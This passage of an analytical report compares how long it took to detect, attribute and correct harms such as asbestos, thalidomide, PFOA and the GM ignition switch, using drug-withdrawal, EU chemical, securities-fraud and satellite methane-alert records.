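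Attribution took another six years, mostly because Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, had approved a stronger version in April 2006 without giving it a new part number. Anyone who looked up the part would conclude that the switches in the 2005 and 2008 cars were identical. When GM's investigators noticed that the airbag failures stopped with the 2008 models, they therefore had an apparent reason to rule the switch out. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her family sued. An engineer working for their lawyer took old and new switches apart and found that they were visibly different. The lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with this in April 2013.

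GM told the regulator in February 2014 that it would recall the cars, and the recall soon covered 2.6 million of them. Repairs started that spring. A fund that GM set up eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company's outside investigator, Anton Valukas, reported that engineers had classed sudden stalling as an inconvenience to customers instead of a safety defect, and that committees had agreed on action that nobody took. He did not find a deliberate cover-up by the company as a whole. But in a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the regulator from the spring of 2012. Disorganization therefore seems to explain most of the delay, and concealment seems to explain the last part.

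### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as a sedative safe enough to buy without a prescription. The drug could stop a baby's arms and legs from forming if the mother took it early in pregnancy. The first known victim was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought samples home before the drug went on sale.

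Detection took almost four years because babies were born several months after the damage was done, each clinic saw only a few cases, and West Germany had no national register of birth defects that would have shown the increase. Two doctors presented cases of the limb defect at a conference in September 1960 but did not know the cause. Colleagues suspected radiation, viruses and household chemicals.

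Attribution was quick once somebody asked the mothers which pills they had taken. The defect was so rare that even a few cases stood out, and women could often remember the pills or find a record of them. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, telephoned Grünenthal with his suspicions on 15 November 1961 and spoke at a medical meeting three days later. The company at first resisted and offered officials a warning label, but it announced the drug's withdrawal as soon as a Sunday newspaper published the story on 26 November. Stopping sales required no new equipment, and patients had other sedatives. Even so, Japan did not withdraw the drug until September 1962. By then thalidomide had injured about 10,000 babies worldwide.

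### The stage lengths compared

Lengths are in years, with the dates that bound each stage.

| Case | Detection | Attribution | Mobilization | Enforcement | Total | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, UK | 8 (1890–1898) | 32 (to 1930) | 1 (to 1931) | 68 (to 1999) | 109 | Enforcement |
| Leaded gasoline, US | Under 1 (1924) | 49 (to 1973) | About 0 (1973) | 13 (to 1986) | 62 | Attribution |
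| PFOA near the DuPont plant | Up to 47 (1951–1998) | 14 (to 2012) | −10 (back to 2002) | 13 (to 2015) | 64 | Detection |
| GM ignition switch | 2 (2004–2007) | 6 (to 2013) | 1 (to 2014) | Under 1 (2014) | 10 | Attribution |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | 3.7 (1956–1960) | 1.2 (to 1961) | Days | Days | 4.9 | Detection |

Mobilization is never the longest stage, even though campaigns, lawsuits and newspaper stories make up much of these histories. This is probably because most of the campaigning happened before anyone had settled the cause, so those years fall under attribution by definition.

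In four of the five cases, moving one or two disputed dates can change which stage is longest. The exception is thalidomide, whose longest stage is the same on any reasonable choice of dates. If attribution for asbestos ended in 1964, with the agreement on mesothelioma, and formal action against the product began with the 1976 committee, then attribution took 66 years, mobilization 12 and enforcement 23. For leaded gasoline, if only harm to the general public counts, Patterson's 1965 paper is arguably the first outside record, and most of the delay moves into detection. If PFOA made nobody ill until 1984, detection took 14 years, the same as attribution. If the trooper's report was already good enough to act on, GM's six years of attribution become seven years of mobilization.

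The effective remedy can also be hard to date. American asbestos use had already fallen by 97 percent thirty years before the 2024 ban, so the ban stopped very little of the harm. British use had also dropped considerably by 1999, so enforcement there probably took less than 68 years.

### Starting from private knowledge

Counting from when the company knew, instead of from first harm, changes the length of the detection stage and the total. The figures for PFOA change the most. Counting from the 1961 rat studies, detection took 37 years and correction took 54. Counting from the 1984 water tests, detection took 14 years and correction took 31. A whistleblower with the 1984 results could have brought detection forward by 14 years.

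The counts for leaded gasoline and the ignition switch are longer if they start from what the companies knew before anyone was hurt. A DuPont executive described tetraethyl lead as very poisonous in a 1922 letter, two years before the deaths at the plants. DeGiorgio accepted the ignition switch in 2002 although it failed GM's own specification. Counting from 2002, detection of the switch defect took five years instead of two, and the total rises from 10 years to 12. But the failed specification does not show that GM knew the switch would kill people, and Valukas concluded that for years its engineers did not understand that a stalled car would lose its airbags.

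Outsiders knew about the harm from asbestos first. Deane published her warning decades before the American manufacturers commissioned their research on the dust, so the firms' secrecy could not have delayed detection. The firms withheld information about cancer, which prolonged the argument over the cause. Grünenthal's knowledge of thalidomide's harms is the hardest to date. The company was receiving doctors' reports of nerve damage in adults by 1959, about a year before the first was published, but historians still dispute whether anyone there connected the drug with birth defects before Lenz called.

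### How companies slowed attribution

Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make the evidence of harm look weaker or more disputed than it is. One of the asbestos industry's methods was to control the data. White reports that Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, medically examined its workers but did not tell those who had asbestosis, which kept compensation claims down. In 1936 a group of asbestos companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that nothing be published without their consent. By 1943 the laboratory's director had seen an unusual number of lung tumours in mice. The account of the experiments published in 1951 omitted the tumours.

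Metropolitan Life, which insured Johns-Manville's employees, also helped shape the record. Around 1930 its doctors X-rayed asbestos workers and found many with damaged lungs. Before they published the survey in 1935, lawyers for Johns-Manville asked them to change the draft so that asbestosis would seem milder than silicosis, a similar disease from silica dust that states were beginning to compensate. The published paper described it as milder. Lawyers for sick workers obtained letters about this in the 1970s, and White notes that claimants later sued the insurer for failing to disclose what the research had shown.

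Companies can change the balance of published papers even after a hazard is well established. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* explains that governments stop funding studies of a question they regard as settled, which leaves only funders who want to unsettle it. New papers then favor those funders' position, and a reviewer who counts papers may report a new consensus. Le Menestrel and Rode add that companies can get this result without falsifying anything, by choosing which studies to pay for or by holding a symposium and publishing the proceedings without peer review.

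Companies and their allies have also targeted individual scientists. Cranor's *Protecting early warners and late victims* lists researchers who were harassed for their warnings, including Selikoff, Patterson and Needleman. Two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for the lead industry accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. The inquiries cleared him but took years.

It is hard to say how many years all of this added, because asbestos disease would have been slow to prove anyway. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories usually become less dusty in the meantime, so the proof concerns conditions that no longer exist. The owner can then say that today's workers are safe, and nobody can refute this for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". Murray accepted a version of the owner's argument in 1906, before there was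 much of an industry campaign. Smoking also made asbestos disease harder to prove, because it caused lung cancer in the same workers.

Comparing countries shows roughly how much of the delay was due to the science itself. German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos caused lung cancer, and let workers claim compensation for it in 1943. Britain did so only in the mid-1980s, some thirty years after Doll's study, and only for workers who also had asbestosis. The link was easier for German officials to see because fewer people smoked then. But missing evidence alone can't explain a gap of about forty years between two industrial countries. Some of the gap must come from how much proof each government demanded, which industry could influence.

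### Famous cases and hindsight

Most of these cases became famous because they went badly. The European Environment Agency says that every case study in its 2001 report was a hazard with early warnings and no preventive action. A collection like this exaggerates the typical delay, and it can also make the wrong stage look slowest. Suppose that mobilization always takes 5 years, while attribution takes 2 years for nineteen harms out of twenty and 40 years for the twentieth. Mobilization is the longer stage in 95 percent of cases, but someone looking for scandals will choose the twentieth harm and conclude that attribution causes the longest delay. Records of every drug withdrawal, including little-known ones, avoid part of this bias.

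The histories also leave out harms that nobody has noticed. If there are many, detection is a bigger problem than known cases can show. PFOA might still be one of them if Tennant had kept no cattle, or had not found a lawyer willing to sue DuPont.

Hindsight also makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. Deane's report discussed four dusty trades, and inspectors and doctors of the time warned about many other things. A historian who knows that asbestos kills can search the old volumes for the word and find her warning. Few people search them for warnings about materials that turned out to be harmless, so we cannot tell how often a warning like hers was right. Le Menestrel and Rode make a related argument that blame often overlooks the mixed and even contradictory motives of decision-makers.

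### False alarms

If most early warnings were wrong, a long attribution stage would be needed to avoid banning safe products. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed this question in *Lessons from health hazards*, part of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report. They searched the literature, much of it by critics of regulation, for cases where governments had supposedly acted against a risk that was not real. They found 88 claimed false alarms and confirmed four: the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976, the 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

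About a third of the other claims concerned risks that turned out to be real, and the science was still unsettled for another third. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

We can't infer from four out of 88 how often warnings turn out to be false, because the 88 are cases that somebody complained about, not a sample of all warnings. Hansen and Tickner also counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent. This excluded unsettled cases, some of which may prove to be false alarms. If we count only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks, about one in eight was false.

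The definition also excludes products that companies drop without an order from a regulator. One example is Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy, which its American manufacturer stopped selling in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, but pregnant American women with severe nausea had no approved drug for it until 2013, when US regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again.

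A false alarm can also injure people directly. In 1976, after a new flu strain infected soldiers at one army base, about 40 million Americans were vaccinated against an epidemic that never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people. The president had decided to vaccinate about two months after the first infections. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were signs of an epidemic, but the others thought distributing it would then take too long.

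## Large records of drugs, chemicals and securities fraud

A list of every medicine that countries have withdrawn for safety reasons includes quick, forgotten corrections as well as scandals, so it should show the usual delay better than five famous histories do. Researchers and officials have compiled such lists for drugs, for chemicals in the European Union, for false accounting in the United States and for bribes to foreign officials. But they did so to answer other questions, and none of the lists dates all four stages.

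### Withdrawn drugs

The largest list is in Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016). They searched World Health Organization records, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical journals for medicines that at least one country had withdrawn because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. They left out herbal products, non-prescription medicines and drugs that companies had dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each medicine, they recorded the years when it went on sale, when somebody first reported the side effect that led to its withdrawal, and when any country first withdrew it.

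| Median number of years | All 462 drugs | 286 drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 | 4 |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 | 3 |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 10 |

The time from launch to first report roughly corresponds to detection, and the time from report to withdrawal combines attribution, mobilization and enforcement. The times vary widely around these medians. Among the drugs launched after 1960, at least a quarter were withdrawn in the year of the first report, while another quarter stayed on sale for at least eight more years.

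This period matches detection only roughly because it starts at launch instead of at the first injury. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and 1,000 people start taking it each year. On average the first injury would come after about ten years, which shouldn't count toward the correction latency. With a common side effect, the first injury would probably come within months of launch. Onakpoya and his co-authors had no dates for the first injuries. They thought the gap between an injury and its publication was unlikely to affect their results much, but they also cited research showing that doctors seldom report side effects.

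The first withdrawal can also come well before most patients are safe. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in only one country. A separate paper, *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), dates the first withdrawal of the slimming drug sibutramine to 2002, when Italy suspended it temporarily. It stayed on the market in the rest of Europe and the United States until 2010. Its recorded delay between report and withdrawal is zero years, although the delay for most patients was about eight years.

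Even when deaths were reported, drugs were often slow to come off the market. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) found 95 drugs for which death was a stated reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 came off the market within a year of the first reported death and another 12 within the second year. The other 38, or 47 percent, took more than two years. At least 16 of the 95 drugs were still on sale in some countries after others had withdrawn them.

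The time to withdrawal varied greatly with the type of harm. Withdrawal came an average of four years after the first reported death when patients had died after taking a normal dose, and 13 years after it when they had died of overdoses. Among the slimming drugs, the median time from report to withdrawal was six months for those that damaged the heart and seven years for those that people abused. Withdrawals may have been slower for overdoses and addiction because these are easy to blame on the patient. Regulators may also have thought that such drugs were safe enough for people who followed the instructions.

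Some withdrawals did not last. Doctors recorded the first death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. A list of first withdrawals gives 1974 as the end date for Sweden and leaves out the four years when people could buy the drug again.

### Why the medians do not add up

In the table, 8 years plus 6 years makes 14, but the median from launch to withdrawal is 18. This isn't a mistake. A median is the middle value when all the cases are in order, and the drug in the middle for one interval need not be in the middle for another. Three invented drugs are enough to show the problem:

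| | Launch to report | Report to withdrawal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Drug B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Drug C | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Average | 4 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

Each drug's two intervals add up to its total. The average intervals also add up to the average total, but the median intervals don't add up to the median total, because drugs A and C were each slow in a different stage. Someone who saw only the interval medians might conclude that a typical drug takes four years, when two of the three took eleven.

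Detection's share of the time therefore has to be calculated from the dates for each drug, not by dividing 8 by 18 to get 44 percent. Onakpoya and colleagues published complete dates for 24 of their 25 slimming drugs. The median times were 12.5 years from launch to first report, 4 years from first report to withdrawal, and 23 years from launch to withdrawal. (Their text gives 11 years from report to withdrawal, which does not match their table.) The averages for the two intervals were 13.8 and 6.8 years, or 20.6 in total, so about two-thirds of the time passed before the first report. The interval before the first report was the longer one for 16 of the 24 drugs.

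Slimming drugs may not be typical, since many were amphetamines or close relatives from the 1940s and 1950s, when hardly anyone systematically collected reports of side effects. But in the larger list, too, the median wait for a report was longer than the median wait for everything after it.

### Earlier reports and later withdrawals

The more recently a drug was launched, the sooner its first report appeared. The time from report to withdrawal did not consistently improve after 1960, and drugs with early reports did not get through the remaining stages any faster. Drugs linked to deaths followed the same pattern.

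Earlier detection helped get drugs withdrawn sooner. If the first report comes four years sooner and the wait after it stays the same, the withdrawal also comes four years sooner. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the shorter total time on the market mainly to earlier reports. In the earlier example, where proof always needed 1,000 injuries, a faster first report only lengthened the wait that followed. If most drugs worked like that, early reports would tend to be followed by long waits, but the researchers found no such relationship.

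One explanation is that regulators seldom waited for so much proof. For 330 of the 462 drugs, or 71 percent, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Such reports can be enough when the harm is as distinctive as thalidomide's, or when a patient dies within minutes of an injection. In other cases regulators acted on suspicion that nobody had tested. The 2015 paper cites a follow-up of 63 suspected side effects that medical journals had described in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and only three had support from controlled studies. For many drugs, then, attribution ended when officials decided the suspicion was strong enough, and that decision is hard to separate from the start of formal action.

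Regulators may now be demanding more evidence before withdrawing a drug. Case reports were the best evidence for 85 percent of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64 percent of those launched in the 1990s, and 35 percent of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group has only 26 drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that waiting for further studies may partly explain why the delay between a first death and withdrawal has not shortened in sixty years. They propose that regulators suspend a drug while the studies run. Natalizumab, for example, was taken off the market after deaths and later returned with safeguards.

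Some of the apparent improvement in detection comes from the list of withdrawals ending in 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could be on the list only if somebody reported the harm and a country withdrew the drug within eight years, while a drug launched in 1965 had 48 years. Harm from recent drugs would therefore seem to be detected faster even if nothing had changed. The same bias should also shorten the measured time from report to withdrawal, so the lack of consistent improvement there is more worrying than it first appears.

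### Chemicals in the European Union

Chemical companies in the EU can start selling a substance within three weeks of registering it, and officials do most of the checking later. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of 190 environmental groups, looked at 1,109 chemical files from 2007 to 2022 to see how long this takes. The EEB campaigns for faster and stricter controls, so it had an interest in finding delays, but it took its dates from the EU's own chemicals agency. The EEB's *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe* divides the process into three steps:

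- Identifying the hazard takes about 12 years. This is an outside estimate, because officials do not record the length of this step. It consists of about 5 years to check the company's data and 7 to evaluate the substance.
- Discussing what to do takes a median of 1 year and 8 months.
- Adopting a control takes a median of 5 years and 7 months for a restriction, which bans or limits a substance. It takes 9 years and 3 months for authorisation, which bans a substance except for uses that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has approved.

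These steps match attribution, mobilization and enforcement fairly well. Detection is missing because a file begins with a chemical rather than a sick person. Officials can also restrict a substance because laboratory tests show it is dangerous, before anyone knows of a victim, so some files have no first harm to count from.

The EEB added the medians for discussion and adoption and concluded that control takes "around a decade". Adding the 12 years for identifying the hazard would give 19 or 23 years. These totals are approximate at best and could be too high or too low, because they are sums of medians and the steps do not all concern the same chemicals. The EEB's figures for the five parts of the restriction procedure (18, 17, 1, 19 and 18 months) add up to 73 months, but the figure for the whole procedure is 67.

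If the 12-year estimate is roughly right, attribution is the longest stage. The EEB blames poor data from companies, since 93 percent of the registrations the agency had checked lacked vital information about hazard or exposure. A company can therefore prolong attribution without paying for contrary research, by submitting an incomplete file and waiting for officials to ask for the rest. The law also sets no binding deadline for officials to decide whether a substance is harmful, according to Anca's article for the EEB, *EU's decade-long bureaucratic journey to stop dangerous use of chemicals*.

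The later steps do have deadlines. The Commission has three months to draft a decision after the agency's expert committees give their opinion. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, from October 2024, supports the EEB's complaint that the Commission misses this deadline. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, looked at companies' applications to keep using particularly dangerous substances. The Commission took 14.5 months on average to draft a decision on these applications. Only 38 of 189 completed cases finished within a year of the experts' opinions, and the slowest took 54 months.

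A company that applies on time may keep using the substance until there is a decision, so it profits from a slow decision. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies were sending in incomplete applications for this reason. She recommended rejecting such applications promptly.

The Commission replied that it had received far more applications than it expected, that court rulings had forced it to reassess pending files, and that member states disagreed. It also worried that companies would sue if it rejected applications that the experts had supported. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* closed the case in June 2025. In it, a new Ombudsman accepted that these factors might have contributed to the delays but did not accept that they excused them. She also thought the Commission might be adding to the delay by sounding out governments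 before it finalised its drafts. Sounding out governments is a kind of mobilization within the enforcement stage, since officials are checking whether they have enough support before they commit themselves.

In April 2022 the Commission published a list of chemicals that it planned to restrict soon. Hermann, Duguy and colleagues (2026) checked the 22 most definite plans on behalf of the EEB and the legal campaign group ClientEarth, and judged in *Restrictions Roadblock report* that 14 had stalled. For seven of these the formal procedure had not begun, and the other seven were waiting for the Commission's draft or for member states to vote on it. The report's summary lists six restrictions as adopted, but its details show that five are in force and the sixth, on chemicals in babies' nappies, was abandoned. For the five in force, the Commission missed its three-month deadline by an average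 of 25 months.

The list may even have delayed the regulation of some substances. Hermann and colleagues say that the chemicals agency stopped considering some listed substances for authorisation because it expected restrictions, which then did not start. They call the Commission the "chief roadblock", but by the EEB's figures the process usually takes 67 months, and only about 19 of those pass between the Commission's receipt of the experts' opinion and the rule's publication. Preparing the proposal took 18 months and the experts' opinion took 17, though the law allows about a year for each.

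They estimate that delays in six files led to 98,355 tonnes of pollution. They multiplied each substance's annual releases by the length of the delay, just as the constant-rate model multiplies r by T. Lead from shooting and fishing makes up 86 percent of the total. The calculation assumes that each restriction would have stopped all releases on the day it took effect, so the true figure is probably lower.

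### Accounting fraud and bribery

In financial records, time is measured from a different starting point. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Justice Department acted against companies for false accounting between 1978 and 2002. The average case took more than 50 months from the end of the false accounting to the end of the legal proceedings.

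This figure therefore leaves out the years in which the company was publishing false accounts, when investors were paying too much for the shares. Most of the 50 months may also come after the effective remedy, because once the truth is public, new investors no longer rely on the false accounts, even if the legal case continues for years. So the figure is a poor measure of correction latency, although it is a good measure of how long punishment takes.

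A more recent study, *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2019), measures the length of the official investigation separately. It uses the dates of all 12,861 formal investigations that the SEC closed between January 2000 and August 2017, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The 3,948 investigations of listed companies lasted slightly over three years on average. The data include cases that the SEC dropped, which Karpoff and colleagues could not include, but the SEC would not provide the outcomes.

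An investigation is mostly part of enforcement, but investigators spend much of their time on attribution, finding out what happened and who was responsible. The two stages overlap, as they did with PFOA.

Most investors do not know when a company is under investigation. Only 19 percent of the listed companies had disclosed the investigation by the tenth trading day, and 44 percent by the time it closed. Blackburne and colleagues found that executives at companies that later fared very badly sold unusual amounts of stock around the day the investigation opened, which spared them substantial losses. Outside investors were harmed for longer because the investigations were not public.

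Foreign bribery cases take even longer. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collected 427 cases that ended in the years after its anti-bribery treaty took effect in 1999. Rohde and Tidman (2015) report that, in these cases, the average time from the last criminal act to the final sanction rose from 2 years in 1999 to 7.3 years in 2013. Almost half took five to ten years. This interval could include parts of all four stages, but it excludes the years when the company was still paying bribes.

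The OECD suggested that bribery schemes had become more sophisticated and that more defendants were going to trial. The treaty's date may also have contributed. A country that first outlawed foreign bribery in 1999 could not punish a ten-year-old bribe that year, so the early cases had to be short.

In bribery cases, the detection stage often ended when a company reported itself. Defendants reported the bribery in one case out of three, and law enforcement started only 13 percent of cases, according to Global Compliance News' *OECD's foreign bribery report released* (2014). These companies had mostly found the bribes through internal audits or while checking a business they were buying. In the drug records, by contrast, doctors supplied most of the published reports of deaths.

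### The share price falls before the verdict

On the day news of false accounting first came out, the company's shares fell by an average of 25 percent compared with the market, and by a median of 18 percent. Karpoff and colleagues could calculate this for 328 companies. In more than half of the cases they identified, the news was the company's own announcement of accounting irregularities. Shares fell by about 5 percent when regulators announced how a case had ended, since they had already lost value by then.

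Across all the announcements in a case, companies lost 38 percent of their market value on average. About a quarter of the loss was the share price returning to what it would have been with honest accounts. Another 9 percent of the loss reflected expected fines and settlements. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, because customers, suppliers and lenders would now demand better terms from a company that had lied. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies. The largest penalty therefore came from the market, and much of it arrived around the end of detection, years before the legal proceedings ended.

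There are several reasons to doubt that all corporate harms work this way. If they did, slow courts would matter much less. Publishing the truth about false accounts largely repairs the problem, because investors stop overpaying, but publishing a drug's side effects does not take it off the shelves. The market penalty also depends on people who do business with the company changing their terms because they fear it will cheat them next. Somebody who lives near a chemical plant has no contract with it to change.

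The penalty also falls on shareholders, including the people the fraud deceived, while the managers responsible may already have sold their shares. The 25 percent figure comes only from cases that ended in government action. News of smaller irregularities, which regulators never pursued, probably moved share prices less.

### The longest stage in each field

| Record | Interval | Typical length in years | Stages included |
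|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn drugs | Launch to first report | 8 | Detection, plus any time before the first injury |
| Withdrawn drugs | First report to first withdrawal | 6 | Attribution, mobilization and enforcement |
| EU chemicals | Identifying the hazard | About 12 (estimate) | Attribution |
| EU chemicals | Discussing controls | 1.7 | Mobilization |
| EU chemicals | Adopting a control | 5.6 or 9.3 | Enforcement |
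| US false accounting | End of violation to end of proceedings | Over 4 | Parts of all four |
| SEC investigations | Opening to closing | 3 | Enforcement and some attribution |
| Foreign bribery | Last criminal act to sanction | 7.3 | Parts of all four |

For drugs, detection was probably the longest stage, since it took longer than the other three combined, but this assumes that people were injured soon after launch. If Onakpoya and colleagues are right that reports quickly followed injuries, most of the eight years came before the first harm, and the longest stage must be one of the three that their data merge. For chemicals, the longest stage was attribution, if the outside estimate is correct. For securities fraud, the evidence points to enforcement, but only because the records start too late to show how long a typical fraud went on before anyone noticed.

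Differences in the law probably explain some of this. A drug company has to test its product on patients before selling it, which catches many common side effects but misses rarer ones that take years to notice. Chemical companies can sell first, so officials have to study a product's safety while it is on the market. In accounting cases, the company's own books prove the offence, and the SEC can demand them once it opens a formal investigation.

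As in the five case histories, mobilization was not clearly the longest stage in any of these fields. But only the EU chemical files measure mobilization separately, and only for files that moved on to the next step.

### Harms that nobody corrected

Nearly all of these figures come from completed cases. A drug enters the records when a country withdraws it, and a fraud enters when the government acts against it. The records omit dangerous products still on sale and frauds that nobody has pursued, so they make correction look faster than it is.

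This error can be large. Suppose 100 harmful products go on sale at the same time, and regulators remove 5 percent of the remaining products each year. The average product will stay on sale for 20 years. If a researcher lists the products removed in the first 20 years, the list will contain about 64 products, which were on sale for an average of just under nine years. It will omit the other 36, which are still injuring people, because they have no removal date. Lists like this one therefore understate the usual delay, although famous case histories exaggerate it.

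Counting open cases too reduces the problem. Hermann and colleagues followed all 22 planned restrictions instead of only the finished ones. Seven of the files had gone four years without a formal start, even though the Commission had already named the chemicals as priorities. For those with a well-established hazard, mobilization had lasted four years and was not over, compared with a median of 1 year and 8 months for files that got through this stage. If harms tend to get stuck at this stage, the records will understate its length more than that of any other, because a harm that no authority takes up never produces a file.

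The number of harms missing from these records is hard to estimate. Fewer than 2 percent of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn, according to figures that Onakpoya and colleagues cite. Most of the others are presumably safe enough, and regulators have dealt with some of the rest by adding warnings, which this list does not count. But a drug whose harms nobody has noticed would look the same as a safe one. The records probably miss more harms in poorer countries. The researchers found 309 products withdrawn in Europe and 63 in Africa, where more than half the countries had no drug regulator's website as of 2009. Karpoff and colleagues likewise had no count of companies that falsified their accounts and were not caught.

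Sixteen of the countries in the anti-bribery treaty have never reported punishing anyone for bribing a foreign official, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026), so the average of 7.3 years excludes them. If they began prosecuting their oldest cases, the average would rise, and enforcement would appear to be getting slower even though it had improved.

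## What happened when only one stage changed

The average times for drugs, chemicals and frauds suggest which stage was long, but not how much sooner the remedy would have come if that stage had been shorter. Drugs whose side effects doctors reported late may also have been the ones whose harm was hardest to prove, in which case an earlier report would have saved little time. Better evidence comes from cases where one stage changed suddenly and the others stayed roughly the same. If outsiders start noticing a harm years sooner but the remedy arrives no sooner, most of the delay must come from later stages. If remedies suddenly become common once outsiders notice the harm sooner, slow detection was holding them back.

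No real case perfectly isolates a change in one stage, because laws and public attitudes may change in the same years. Methane leaks and accounting fraud come fairly close.

### Methane leaks seen from space

Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, causes about a third of current global warming. Oil and gas companies release it through worn pipes, faulty valves and unlit flares, which are meant to burn off unwanted gas. Methane is invisible, so a leak in a remote field could go unnoticed outside the company for years. Since 2023 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has run the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellites to find large leaks and alerts governments and companies.

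The International Energy Agency's guide for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, describes the procedure. Satellites with a wide view find regions with unusually high methane, and others with a resolution of about 30 metres locate the facility. AI software scans the new images for plumes, and at least two experts check each one it finds. Analysts then use records of oil and gas sites and their owners to identify the likely operator. The alert usually goes out within a week of the satellite's observation.

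An alert completes detection and most of attribution, since it gives the location and the probable company, though not the broken part. It does much less for mobilization and enforcement, because nobody has to act on it.

UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024) reported that only 15 of the first 1,200 alerts had received a response. Later counts come from UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025), a June UNEP press release (2026), and Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026), which covers UNEP's announcement at the November climate talks.

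| Date of count | Alerts since the start | Response rate | Confirmed fixes since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,200 | 1% | 6 |
| Late 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | Over 40 |
| November 2026 | Not given | Not given | 46 |

A response means that somebody investigated the leak and sent information back to UNEP, whether or not anybody repaired it. According to Argus Media, recipients acknowledged 43 percent of the alerts from the first nine months of 2024 but gave a proper response to only about 1 percent.

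*Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026), the alert team's own summary, counts leaking sites instead of alerts. The team had notified governments or companies about more than 1,500 sites, heard back about just over 170 (about 11 percent), and confirmed an effective fix at nearly 25 (less than 2 percent). If slow detection had been the main obstacle, a warning within a week should have led to far more repairs.

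The confirmed fixes are cases that UNEP says the system "facilitated or verified", so operators might have made some of them without the alerts.

### Slow replies and quick repairs

Many repairs were quick once someone responded to the problem. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025), a paper on the system's software, describes a faulty valve and a leaking pipe in Oman that were fixed within 48 hours of the alert. In Nigeria, replacing the faulty equipment behind a six-month leak took less than two weeks.

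A pipeline in Turkmenistan shows the difference between mobilization and enforcement most clearly. UNEP first sent an alert about it in October 2024. A satellite detected methane there again on 22 June 2025, and the state gas company, Turkmengaz, repaired it on 24 June. If the pipe leaked throughout, it took about eight months to get the company to act and two days to make the repair.

These examples probably make repairs look easier than they usually are, because leaks that are simple to fix are the first to be counted as successes. Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, tried and failed to stop a persistent leak in the Gulf of Mexico, and is now studying what new infrastructure it would need. For leaks like this one, enforcement may well be the longest stage.

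Who receives an alert seems to greatly affect whether anyone responds. The IEA guide reports that nearly a third of leaking sites get a response in countries that have named an official to receive alerts. In the 14 notified countries without one, the rate is 2 percent, and nine of them have never responded. If a country has not named an official, UNEP sends the alert to the country's representative to the organization and hopes the representative passes it on to someone who can contact the operator.

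Appointing a contact costs very little and might shorten mobilization. But governments that care about methane are more likely to appoint one, and they would probably have responded more often anyway, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the appointment.

Yemen has little equipment of its own for detecting methane, yet its national oil company investigates every alert and has temporarily shut down fields where repairs failed. A lack of equipment therefore doesn't fully explain why some alerts go unanswered. Legal authority may help more. Argentina's provinces own the oil and gas beneath them, and the provincial officials who receive alerts have answered every one. After one alert, inspectors in Neuquén province found that an operator had been releasing unburned gas, contrary to what it had first told them.

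### Alerts without penalties

The low number of repairs can be read more favourably. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues say that, according to the responses so far, most of the plumes came from short, permitted events such as planned work and emergency releases. Many of these would be over before the alert arrived. In Libya, for example, strong winds blew out a flare, and the operator relit it about four hours later. Other operators have made temporary repairs or started work that will take months or years, which the team does not yet count as fixes.

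This explanation is based on the one in nine sites that sent information back. Operators that are breaking the rules have more reason not to answer than operators with permits, so the unanswered alerts could include a larger share of leaks that somebody ought to stop.

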